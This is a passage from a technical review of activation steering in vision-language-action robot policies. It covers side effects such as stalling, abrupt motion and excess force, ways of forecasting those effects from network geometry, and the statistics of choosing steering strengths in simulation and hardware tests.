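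Verbal correction may not help. In simulation, Grant and colleagues told unedited π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. An operator who notices a steered arm heading for the wrong object should use the stop button.

### Removing one feature, and stalling

Grant and colleagues also made a much smaller edit, setting one sparse-autoencoder feature to zero and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They repeated this for 15,096 concept-task pairs across five VLAs. In the table, a removal "ruins" a task if it lowers the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

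| Policy | Combinations with no change in success | How often removal ruined the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | At least 40% of combinations, in most layers of the action expert |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% | At least 40% of combinations, in most layers of the part that generates actions |
| OpenVLA, continuous version | 92% | Under 10% in almost every layer |
| X-VLA, a smaller VLA with about a billion parameters | 82% | Under 10% in almost every layer |
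| SmolVLA | 28% | Under 10% in almost every layer of the action expert |

The two columns measure different things. SmolVLA's success rate changed in most cases but rarely collapsed. GR00T's average loss across all the layers studied was only 5 to 10 percentage points, so its fragility is concentrated in the part that generates actions. An evaluator should expect even a one-feature edit to that part, or to π0.5's action expert, to cause breakdown.

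*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split inside π0.5. Editing single features barely affected the vision-language part, while the action expert collapsed with almost every scoring method used to choose which features to edit.

These figures measure task success, so the robot's motion may have changed even where the figures did not. The edit also removes features, whereas steering usually adds or strengthens them. The results are a good guide to which parts of a network are fragile, but they don't reliably predict what a particular concept vector will do.

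One form of breakdown is stalling. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, failed rollouts typically ended in commands close to zero, which left the arm in place. If nothing else in the scene changes, OpenVLA then receives the same image and produces the same command, so the stall continues.

The part of the policy that an edit changes may determine whether the robot stalls or moves to the wrong place. In SmolVLA, overwriting the action expert with activations from another task sent the arm to wrong locations, while overwriting the vision-language part usually made it stall until time ran out. Grant and colleagues suggest using this pattern to diagnose failures in policies with separate parts. A decisive movement to the wrong place suggests a disturbed action expert, and no committed movement suggests a disturbed vision-language part.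 The evaluator can also use the pattern to decide which hazard to test first, based on the layer listed in the edit's record.

A stalled arm could do harm if it is holding a pan over a flame or blocking another machine's path, though it harms nobody on an empty table. A sudden stop may also be unsafe because the gripper may still open.

### Speed and force

An edit towards "fast" can make the arm more abrupt without making it faster overall. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, Babu and colleagues found that strong fixed steering lowered the arm's average speed from 17.5 to 11.9 centimetres a second. But when the arm moved faster than 20 centimetres a second, it exceeded that threshold by 6.2 centimetres a second instead of 3.6, with large differences between rollouts. For the same moving mass, this increase from 23.6 to 26.2 centimetres a second raises the kinetic energy by about 23%. An evaluator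 who checks only the average speed would conclude that the edit had made the robot gentler. In the rollouts shown for speed steering, abrupt movements knocked over nearby objects.

Excess force is still an inference, and its severity depends on the robot's controller. Suppose the mug is already touching the top of the microwave, the edit keeps commanding 2 millimetres upwards per step, and the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. If the controller measures each command from the arm's actual position, the arm presses with about 2 newtons. If it measures each command from the previous target, the target keeps rising, and the force reaches 60 newtons after 30 steps. The evaluator should find out which method the controller uses before allowing any contact.

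The hardware experiment also revealed a less obvious cause of oversized commands. When Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in π0.5's action expert, its corrections no longer depended on the random noise it had started from, so it subtracted the noise from the recorded run instead:

final action = recorded action + (current noise − recorded noise)

In a simulated check with two samples of fresh noise, the errors had sizes of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with only 1.03 for the recorded action. On the real arm, the leftover noise weakened the redirection and exaggerated the gripper's movements. Reusing the recorded noise solved the problem. Unlike overwriting, adding a concept vector doesn't cut the link between the noise and its correction, so the error should be much smaller. Any edit that overwrites the action expert needs this check before it runs on hardware.

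Jin and colleagues limited how strongly they scaled features on their real robot because aggressive edits can cause large movements that endanger the robot and people nearby. So people who have run such edits treat this danger as a practical concern, although the published figures on it come from simulation.

### From full replacement to ordinary steering

The best evidence for the "wrong object" and "wrong place" entries comes from full replacement, which is a much stronger edit than adding a concept vector. Grant and colleagues measured how far the injected activations were from those in normal operation, relative to the normal spread. At one of the two edited layers, the average distance was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that contains 95% of ordinary ones.

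A large edit can make the robot fail at its task, but redirecting the robot also requires the right content in the edit. A random vector of the same length, which lies at least as far out of range, cut success from 95% to 30% in one suite and from 92% to zero in another. The resulting motion was no closer to the recorded task than chance would predict.

Partial replacement can still redirect the robot, or it can disrupt the robot's own task without redirecting it. When Grant and colleagues blended recorded and live activations equally, the robot followed the recorded task in 34 of 35 episodes. With a quarter of the recording, it followed the recorded task in only 4 episodes, but it completed its own task in just 19, compared with 34 without the edit. But when they replaced only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the goals, the robot still did its own task every time in three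 pairs of tasks and 67% of the time in a fourth.

Two other experiments come closer to ordinary steering. In the first, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction. There was no competing instruction, so this doesn't show that the edit would override one. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests that case. When the instruction named one object, editing an average of 2.3 features made the policy go for a different one in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them.

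An edit much smaller than full replacement can thus make a robot take a different object from the one it was told to take. In both experiments, however, the researchers had looked for an edit that would do this. It is unknown how often a vector meant for "high" or "slow" has this effect by accident, and the 99.6% from full replacement is not an estimate of that rate.

Redirection can also be useful. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) add learned directions to the action expert to correct robots that reach for the wrong object. At every policy call, they choose the strengths using a target position supplied by a person or another model. On a real Franka arm, this raised the task score from 32% to 79%. The edit acts on the same part of the network as the replacement in Grant and colleagues' experiments, but it uses a current target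 instead of the old one in the recording.

Gökmen and colleagues also argue that their method cannot invent motions, because it only shifts probability between action chunks that the policy could already produce. This offers limited protection, because their proof concerns a continuous process that starts from Gaussian noise and gives almost any chunk some probability, however small. In the UR10e experiment, the arm had already practised the dangerous motion. For an ordinary concept vector, the evaluator should therefore keep "wrong object" and "wrong place" on the list but leave their frequency blank until it has been measured in rollouts with that exact edit.

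## Predicting side effects before the robot moves

Checking a hazard list by experiment takes many rollouts, and on a real arm the test can cause the harm. Rejecting dangerous edits by examining the network alone would be safer. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on language models. For robots, there is some evidence that activations predict whether an edit will help with a task, but no evidence that they predict what the arm will hit.

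### Why comparing vectors is not enough

Suppose an operator wants to steer towards "high" but worries that this will also affect the grip. The obvious check is the cosine similarity between the "high" vector and an "open the gripper" vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. A value near 0 would suggest that the edit won't affect the grip. If the value is higher, the operator could subtract the "high" vector's component along the gripper vector.

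Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this remedy on two language models with about eight billion parameters each. They derived a steering vector for each of the Big Five personality traits, which include openness and neuroticism, and made the five vectors exactly orthogonal. Another language model then rated the steered text from 1 to 5 on each trait. In Llama 3, the openness score was 2.9 points higher when steering towards openness than when steering away from it, but the neuroticism score was 3.0 points lower. With the original vectors, the differences were 3.1 and 3.5 points, so orthogonality barely reduced the side effect, and it made the text less fluent.

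The rating model may explain part of this, since text that sounds open may also sound calm. A robot's height and grip are separate physical measurements, so these figures don't apply to robots. The geometric problem probably still applies, because later layers respond to their own directions, which may not match the steering vectors.

For example, suppose the "high" vector is (1, 0) and the "grip" vector is (0, 1). Later layers compute height as the first number plus half the second, and grip strength as the second number minus 0.4 times the first. Adding the "high" vector raises the arm by 1 and loosens the grip by 0.4. Adding the "grip" vector tightens the grip by 1 and raises the arm by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the vectors is 0, yet each edit has a side effect, and the side effects have opposite signs.

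Orthogonal vectors may still be useful for applying several edits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for that purpose because the vectors for several traits interfere with each other when simply added together.

### Forecasting side effects in language models

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in three open-weight language models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and then tried to predict them. They studied 67 behaviours, ranging from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they built a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Between 47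 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team added each of these vectors at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, which produced about 128,000 answers per model. A larger language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

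When steering either of two behaviours affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity gives a single value for each pair, so it can't predict both effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best refinement explained 23%. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between an edit's similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests and its effect on refusal, although some researchers use that similarity to check edits.

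They also cite *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) as evidence that vector similarity predicts outcomes poorly. That paper compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 and found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. It didn't compare the vectors with each other or measure effects on other behaviours, so it didn't test that claim. The result is still a useful warning that, in robots, a wide gap between "high" and "low" recordings may be a poor predictor of how well the edit will work.

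The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues needs only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. From these they fit a probe r for each behaviour, a linear model that estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that estimates the activations at the later layer from those at the edited layer. For a steering vector v, the forecast is

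predicted effect = (Wv) · r

W carries the edit forward by four or five layers, where the probe estimates its effect. In the toy example, W would leave the edits unchanged, and the probes would be (1, 0.5) for height and (−0.4, 1) for grip. Unlike cosine similarity, the formula then gives the right side effect for both edits.

The table shows how well the method worked for steering vectors whose side effects were not used to build it. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably.

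| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between forecast and measured effects | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| The same for cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correct sign among the largest tenth of forecasts | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| The same for cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of the largest tenth of real effects that these forecasts include | 19% | 23% | 18% |

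Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which somewhat overstates their results. The forecast ranks effects better than cosine similarity does, but its advantage in predicting their sign is not statistically significant. The last row matters most for safety because it shows that an evaluator who tested only the top tenth of forecasts would miss about four in five of the largest side effects. Testing the top half would still miss about a third.

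The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected rather than on the edit. When the team ranked behaviours by how much other edits had changed them on average, 42 to 54% of the top five were among those the edit being tested changed most, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast. If the same holds for robots, the best guess is that a new edit will disturb the behaviours that earlier edits disturbed most.

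Most of the error came from the probes. When the team ran the edits and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlations were only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. A probe that recognises a behaviour in ordinary text is evidently poor at predicting how steering changes that behaviour. Refitting the probes on the measured side effects of other edits raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70, but that requires running many edits first.

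The method did better at identifying edits that are disruptive overall. The length of Wv ranked the vectors by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Part of this correlation came from differences in steering strength, and correcting for them lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

### Evidence from robots

Nobody appears to have tried this forecast on a VLA. The closest robot evidence comes from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, whose gate multiplies the residual stream by (1 − β)I + βC. To find C, the method collects activations from 15 rollouts per task, usually in the action expert, and separates successes from failures. For the successes it computes the covariance matrix Rₛ, which records how much the activations vary along each direction, and from it

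Cₛ = Rₛ(Rₛ + a⁻²I)⁻¹

The setting a, called the aperture, determines how much variation a direction needs in order to count. A direction with variance λ gets the weight λ / (λ + a⁻²), which is near 1 for large λ and near 0 for small λ. The failures give a matrix C_f in the same way, and the two combine into

C = (Cₛ⁻¹ + (I − C_f)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A direction with weight 0.9 in successes and 0.2 in failures gets a combined weight of 0.73, while one with 0.9 in both gets 0.10. At β = 0.1, a common choice in the experiments, the gate keeps 97% of the activation along the first direction and 91% along the second.

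This mild edit raised π0.5's success rate from 43 to 80% on LIBERO's Long suite and from 57 to 82% on 26 tasks from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, GR00T N1.5 improved from 59 to 75%. On three tasks with a real DROID arm, π0.5 gained about 40 percentage points on average. A gate with the same weights on random directions slightly lowered success on MetaWorld, so the choice of directions mattered. For LIBERO and MetaWorld, however, the team used versions of π0.5 from early in fine-tuning, which had more room to improve than a mature policy. It chose them because the fully trained versions fail too rarely to supply examples of failure.

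The team also used the matrices to choose the settings, picking the layer and aperture from the geometry alone and then trying only a few strengths. This achieved 92 to 93% of the best success rate from a full search, with 3 to 8% as many tests. Geometry can help to find an edit that works, which is easier than proving that an edit is harmless.

The transfer test comes closer to screening. COAST applied gates fitted on one task to other tasks in the same benchmark, on the theory that a gate which suppresses one task's failures should help wherever the failures are similar. It measured the similarity as

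overlap = tr(C_f,source · C_f,target) / tr(C_f,source²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the two failure matrices are identical and 0 if they have no direction in common. Its correlation with the change in success rate was r = 0.30 on LIBERO and r = 0.49 on RoboCasa. The same measure for successes showed no clear relationship.

Some transferred gates lowered success rates. A gate fitted on opening a drawer cut success by 20 percentage points both at closing a fridge and at setting up a coffee mug. The published table lists only the two best results for each target task, so the other gates presumably did no better on these two tasks.

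The table also conflicts with the paper's main results. In the main results, the unsteered policy put the soup and cheese in the basket in 80% of rollouts. The table lists a 67-point gain on that task with a transferred gate, which would bring the success rate to 147%. It also lists a 20-point loss on the coffee mug task, which would bring the success rate to −7% if the policy started at 13%, as in the main results. Perhaps the transfer test used different baselines. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the correlations are tentative.

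### What correlations of this size can screen out

Taken at face value, correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 mean that overlap accounts for 9% and 24% of the variation in transfer gain. Suppose an evaluator has 100 candidate gates and rejects the 50 with the least overlap. If both quantities are normally distributed, then at r = 0.30 about three of the ten worst gates would still pass, and about three of the ten best would be rejected. At r = 0.49, both numbers would be about two, and with no correlation both would be five.

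Such a screen can help an evaluator decide which gates to try first when rollouts are limited. Passing it isn't enough to approve a gate for use, because an evaluator who accepts 50 gates should still expect two or three of them to be among the worst. The task pairs also provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because they all come from the same ten LIBERO or seven RoboCasa tasks.

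The larger problem is that the correlation is with task success, which doesn't measure harm caused along the way. Overlap between failures can't distinguish a missed grasp from a collision if the training labels group the two together.

### Screening an edit without a rollout

No known result predicts collisions from the geometry of a steering edit. The steering vector alone cannot predict collisions caused by overshoot, because it contains no information about the robot's surroundings. Coupling is more promising to predict, because a side effect such as a weaker grip starts as a change inside the policy.

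Side effects are easier to predict in robot policies than in language models because a single pass through a VLA produces a motion command. An evaluator can run the policy on recorded images with and without the edit and compare the commands without moving the arm. Häon and colleagues compared speeds this way. The comparison is more reliable than forecasting the command from W and a probe, but it misses errors that build up over a rollout.

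A reasonable procedure, which nobody has yet validated as a whole, would be:

1. Record rollouts of the unsteered policy in every phase of the task, including the tightest. Store the images, the robot's state, the activations and the clearance to nearby objects.
2. Run the policy on these recordings with the edit, without it, and with a random vector of the same length. For policies like π0, use the same starting noise each time.
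3. Compare the commands phase by phase. Reject the edit if it opens the gripper during carrying, or if the extra movement in one chunk exceeds the clearance. An extra 2 millimetres upwards in each of 16 actions comes to 3.2 centimetres, which is too much for a mug with 3 centimetres to spare.
4. Fit probes for anything the commands don't show directly, such as which object the arm is heading for, and discard those that perform poorly on new recordings. If a probe predicts a change, test that hazard early. If it predicts none, keep the hazard on the list.
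5. Take the remaining edits to simulation, starting with the hazards that earlier edits caused in the same policy.

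## Measuring task success and behaviour at each steering strength

If an edit passes the checks on recorded images, the evaluator tests it in simulation, where the robot acts on the edited commands. The basic experiment is a strength sweep, which runs the policy on the same tasks and starting states at several steering strengths. For each rollout, the evaluator records whether the robot reached the goal and how much of the requested behaviour it showed.

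The evaluator needs both measurements, because a disconnected hook leaves task success intact and a stalled arm is certainly slow.

### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the robot drops its mug in 12% of rollouts when steered towards "high" and in 2% of unsteered rollouts from the same starting states. Steering is then responsible for the increase of ten percentage points, but the reason is still unknown.

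Prompting the policy to make the same change, for example with "carry the mug high", helps to separate the effects of the edit from those of the behaviour it produces. If the prompt raises the arm just as far and the mug falls in 11% of rollouts, carrying the mug high is probably risky in itself, and a different "high" vector won't help. The prompted rollouts also show whether the robot needs an internal edit at all. The evaluator has to measure the arm's height in these rollouts too, because they can't help explain the drops if the policy ignores the added word.

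Steering with a random direction of equal size shows how much damage any disturbance that large would do. If random edits also lead to drops in 12% of rollouts, the policy is fragile at that layer, but if they lead to drops in 2%, the content of the "high" vector matters. The random edit should change the residual stream by the same amount, ‖h′ − h‖, rather than just use the same coefficient. In their hardware tests, Häon and colleagues matched only the coefficient and used a single set of random neurons. One random set may happen to be harmless, so several draws are better.

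Makowski and colleagues ran a sweep with a random control on AwareVLN, a navigation policy that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. The policy wrote out its reasoning in 12% of decisions with its usual camera but in 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower. The team added a vector meant to bring the reasoning back and tested it on 306 decisions.

| Steering strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
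|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with reasoning, "reasoning" vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Decisions with reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The random-vector test rules out the possibility that any steering would make the policy reason. It doesn't show that reasoning improves navigation, and the team's real-world trials only partly settle that. The robot first ran unsteered, and an operator turned steering on at strength 3 only after judging that the robot had failed. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which fits 16 successes in 43 trials and 16 recoveries among the 27 failures. In some of the failed trials, the robot was stuck in a loop. Steering with a random vector, or just more time, might have freed it in a few of them, and trials of both would have settled the question.

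### Fixed strengths on four LIBERO suites

Babu and colleagues tested three fixed steering strengths on OpenVLA, clamping the selected neurons at 5, 10 or 20. They ran 20 seeded rollouts for each of the 40 tasks, so each average below comes from 800 rollouts.

| Average task success | Unsteered | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering for height | 71.4% | 70.8% | 71.3% | 27.4% |
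| Steering for speed | 71.4% | 71.6% | 57.9% | 1.9% |

With 800 rollouts per figure, chance can produce a difference of about four percentage points. The collapse at strength 20 and the loss at strength 10 for speed are therefore real, but the other differences are too small to interpret. With steering for speed at strength 20, about 15 of the 800 rollouts succeeded. The sweep didn't include a prompt or random neurons for comparison, so it can't show whether the content of the edit or its size caused the failures.

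The height edit hardly raised the arm at strength 10, though an evaluator who looked only at task success might approve it. In the Goal, Object and Spatial suites, the gripper's mean height changed by half a centimetre or less at strengths 5 and 10, and in the Long suite it fell by about 1.5 centimetres. At strength 20, the mean height was lower than without steering in every suite.

| Suite | Task success | Mean height (m) | 95th percentile (m) | Area above threshold |
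|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 58% → 10% | 0.832 → 0.723 | 0.940 → 0.841 | 182 → 201 |
| Goal | 77.5% → 41% | 1.056 → 1.041 | 1.194 → 1.187 | 108 → 96 |
| Object | 72% → 33.5% | 0.212 → 0.203 | 0.293 → 0.300 | 4.4 → 2.6 |
| Spatial | 78% → 25% | 1.068 → 1.058 | 1.192 → 1.186 | 91 → 127 |

*Each cell gives the unsteered value, then the value at strength 20. Heights are in the simulator's coordinates.*

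Babu and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between steering and task success. For height in LIBERO, however, steering reduced task success without producing the requested change on average.

The lower mean doesn't prove that the edit pushed the arm down, because repeated fumbling for a grasp near the table would also lower the mean, so the team also reports two other measures.

The 95th percentile is the height that the gripper exceeds only 5% of the time, so fumbling near the table affects it less. It fell in three suites and rose by 7 millimetres in the Object suite, so the edit did little better on this measure.

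The area above threshold adds up the gripper's height over the steps it spends above a fixed level. It rose in two suites and fell in the other two. This measure grows with the length of the rollout, and failed rollouts tend to be long. Suppose one robot spends 100 steps 20 centimetres above the threshold and finishes its task, while another fails after hovering 5 centimetres above it for 900 steps, the limit in these experiments. If only the height above the threshold counts, the first robot scores 20 metre-steps and the second 45.

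This is probably what happened when Babu and colleagues steered X-VLA on the Goal suite. At strength 20 the area almost quadrupled, from 162 to 627, although the mean height fell by 2 centimetres and the 95th percentile by 7. Success dropped from 59% to 25%. Dividing the area by the number of steps would remove most of the problem.

The speed results are more mixed. At strength 10, the arm's average speed fell in three of the four suites. At strength 20, it rose slightly in Long and Goal and fell by 4 to 6 centimetres a second in Object and Spatial. Movements above 20 centimetres a second became faster in every suite at that strength. In simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, another robot dataset, strength 20 produced the requested increase in average speed, from 16.9 to 25.2 centimetres a second, but success fell from 40% to 15%.

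The choice of neurons may partly explain the poor result for height. Babu and colleagues describe selecting ten neurons whose labels match six direction words, including both "up" and "down". Clamping neurons for opposite directions at the same value would partly cancel the effect. It is unclear whether the fixed height edit used this set. It must have differed somehow from the fixed speed edit, because clamping the same neurons at the same value in seeded rollouts would have given both edits the same success rate.

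### A better measure of height, and the same failure

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, measure height only while the robot is carrying something:

carry height = Σ dₜzₜ / Σ dₜ

Here zₜ is the gripper's height at step t, dₜ is the horizontal distance it moves in that step, and the sums run over the steps in which the gripper carries an object. Hovering in place or lifting an object straight up does not raise the measure, because dₜ is then zero.

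The experiments tested a token-emitting variant of OpenVLA on the ten tasks of the Goal suite, with 50 starting states per task. Activation steering clamped 20 "up" neurons at 10 or 20. Small changes to the policy's weights were also trained on two of the tasks, with the other eight held out to see what else those changes affected.

| Condition | Carry height, two training tasks | Success, two training tasks | Success, eight held-out tasks |
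|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Baseline | 99% | 96% |
| Prompt with "high" added | +2 mm | 100% | 96% |
| "Up" neurons clamped at 10 | −7 mm | 88% | 63% |
| "Up" neurons clamped at 20 | No successful rollouts | 0% | 2% |
| Learned weight update, full size | +65 mm | 93% | 54% |
| The same update at 60% of its size | +32 mm | Not given | 93% |

The clamp did not raise the arm here either, even on a measure that ignores fumbling near the table. Adding "high" to the prompt also failed to raise the arm, but it did no harm. The clamp involves no training, so for this method the two groups differ only in which tasks they contain, and the gap between 88% and 63% shows how much the damage depends on the choice of task.

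At strength 10, Tcheng and Zhu found that success over all ten tasks fell from 97% to 68%, whereas Babu and colleagues had found almost no loss at that strength in their earlier sweep on the same suite. Tcheng and Zhu clamped twice as many neurons and used a different checkpoint, so strength 10 was not the same edit in both studies.

The height scores appear to cover only successful rollouts, since there is no score where none succeeded. If a strong edit makes most rollouts fail, the successful ones may be those it affected least. An evaluator should report carry height for every rollout in which the robot lifted the object, along with the number of such rollouts.

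### Learned weight updates and edited action tokens

The weight updates in this experiment have between 8 and 384 adjustable numbers, and the rest of the seven-billion-parameter policy stays fixed. Tcheng and Zhu trained the updates by rewarding high carry height in successful rollouts and penalising success rates below 90%. They used either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that assigns credit to individual actions, or an evolutionary search that scores only whole rollouts. The update in the table has 256 adjustable numbers and was trained with GRPO.

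The penalty protected the two training tasks, but success on the others fell from 96% to 54%. Testing only the training tasks would have missed nearly all of this damage. Tests of activation steering can miss damage in the same way, so an evaluator who tunes the steering strength on two tasks should also run the sweep on others.

Scaling the updates down restored most of the lost task success, but the remaining height gain depended on the update. At full size, an evolutionary update with 256 numbers raised the arm by about 127 millimetres, with held-out success at 24%. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled this update and a GRPO update until held-out success reached 90%, the GRPO update still raised the arm by about 36 millimetres and the evolutionary one by only 10. The evolutionary update had the largest effect at full size but was the worse choice when the robot also had to do its other tasks. Activation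 edits also need to be compared at equal task success.

These results are a good reason to consider a learned update when a robot must carry objects higher, but weaker evidence that changing weights is better than changing activations. The updates were trained on thousands of rollouts with a direct reward for height (12,800 for the GRPO update), whereas the neurons were found by searching for words. The comparison didn't include an activation edit trained on the same reward. The clamp was also tested at only two strengths. A weaker setting might have done less harm, though Babu and colleagues' sweep suggests it was unlikely to raise the arm. The whole study was done in simulation, and each update comes from a single training run.

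Another alternative is to edit the policy's output tokens and leave its activations alone. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) calls this Token Steering and tests it on π0-FAST with a real DROID arm. The user presses a key for one of six directions, and software converts the key press into a velocity and then into the tokens π0-FAST uses for such a motion. The software writes the first few of these tokens into the policy's output, and the policy generates the rest. The tokens run from the coarse shape of a motion to the fine detail, so the user sets only the general direction.

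Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to put "the block" in the bowl, and injected tokens pointing towards one of the blocks. The number of injected tokens served as the steering strength. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

| Injected tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moved the intended block | 38% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
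| Path efficiency | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The percentages are consistent with 16 trials per setting, in which case 100% and 94% differ by one trial. With one token, success was little better than the 25% expected by chance. With more tokens, the arm's paths became less direct, and it sometimes overshot the block. Two tokens were enough here, and adding more caused side effects without improving success.

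In a study with seven users, people who steered the arm this way put a banana in a drawer and closed it in 72.5% of trials, compared with 10% for the robot alone. Much of that gain may come from having a person involved. A comparison with users who drove the arm directly with the same keys would have shown how much came from the steering itself. Chan and Kao also don't count collisions.

Token Steering has a safety advantage because it injects a known velocity, which an evaluator can compare with the clearance around the robot. The policy still generates the rest of the chunk, so that part needs testing. The method can't express a request such as "careful", and it doesn't work on policies like π0 that have no action tokens.

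### Choosing a working range when failure is abrupt

The working range of steering strengths runs from the weakest that produces a useful change to the strongest with acceptable side effects. Such a range may not exist. In Babu and colleagues' height sweep, task success collapsed before the mean height rose by one centimetre.

A range found in one setting also does not carry over to another. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) reports the largest safe strength for steering code-writing models towards a programming language, where "safe" means that every target prompt counts as that language and no control prompt does. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the limit was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. In a model twice that size, it was 0 for Rust and 2 for both PHP and C#.

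Theory offers limited help so far. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice with language models as ad hoc tuning. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) comes closer to a usable forecast by estimating, from a model's weights and one ordinary forward pass, how strongly a single neuron can be driven before the text collapses into repetition. In five Qwen and Llama models, collapse came at 1.37 to 1.65 times the estimate. It was nearly instant once the strength reached that point, apparently because the injected direction suddenly dominates everything else. But Gemma 3 collapsed at 0.31 times the estimate, so an evaluator who relied on the usual factor of 1.5 would have expected collapse at almost five times the actual strength. The method has not yet been tested on robot policies.

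The limit therefore has to come from rollouts, and an abrupt failure is easy to miss between two tested strengths. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) summarises sweeps on language models with a logistic curve, which has one number for the switching point and one for the steepness. For task success the curve would be

S(α) = S₀ / (1 + e^((α − α₅₀)/w))

where S₀ is the unsteered success rate, α₅₀ is the strength at which half of it is gone, and a small w means a steep drop. Babu and colleagues' height results fit many such curves. If success at strength 10 was really at least 70%, w can be anything up to about 2.3, and the point where five percentage points are lost lies anywhere between 13 and 20. A success rate that levels off above zero would not follow this curve, and the edge could then lie just above 10. The fit is useful for choosing the next strength to test, but it can't replace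 testing it.

The next strength to test is 15, halfway between the last good strength and the first bad one, and each later test halves the remaining gap. Bad strengths take few rollouts to identify, because a policy that normally succeeds 71% of the time has only about a 1 in 500 chance of failing five in a row. Tests that stop once there is enough evidence, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), save rollouts at these strengths while controlling the risk of a wrong conclusion.

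Near the edge of the usable steering range, small losses in task success take many more rollouts to detect than large ones. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the uncertainty in a success rate near 50% is about ±30 percentage points after ten rollouts and about ±10 after 100. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes roughly 356 rollouts per policy.

Pairing reduces the number. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares two policies on each scenario i through

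dᵢ = Yᵢ(candidate) − Yᵢ(reference)

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Scenarios in which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing. Suppose that steering turns five successes into failures over 100 starting states and one failure into a success. The estimated loss is four percentage points, with an uncertainty of about five either way. With separate starting states for the two policies, the uncertainty would be about 13. If no outcome changes in 100 pairs, the true loss could still be as high as three points.

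The final comparison also needs starting states that were not used to choose the strength. For fixed steering, Babu and colleagues report whichever strength gave the best result on each task. Averaged over the four suites, this gives 75.6% success with the height edit, better than no steering, although neither strength 5 nor strength 10 alone reached 72%. Picking the better of two equally good settings after 20 rollouts each adds about five points to measured success by chance, so the apparent improvement may not be real. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* avoids this problem by choosing settings on 15 rollouts per task and testing them on 30 others with new configurations.

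An average across tasks can hide the most fragile one, so the strength chosen for use should be well below that task's edge. At strength 20 for height, the Long suite lost 83% of its successes and the Goal suite lost 47%. Near the edge, even a perfect score on one task is only weak evidence of reliability. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 rollouts are compatible with a true success rate of 83%, or about one failure in six.

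## Counting collisions and unsafe contact

A sweep over steering strengths records whether the robot reached its goal and how much its behaviour changed, but neither result measures harm. A robot can knock over a bottle and still complete its task of putting a bowl on a plate. It can also fail the task without hurting anyone, for example by stopping in mid-air with an empty gripper.

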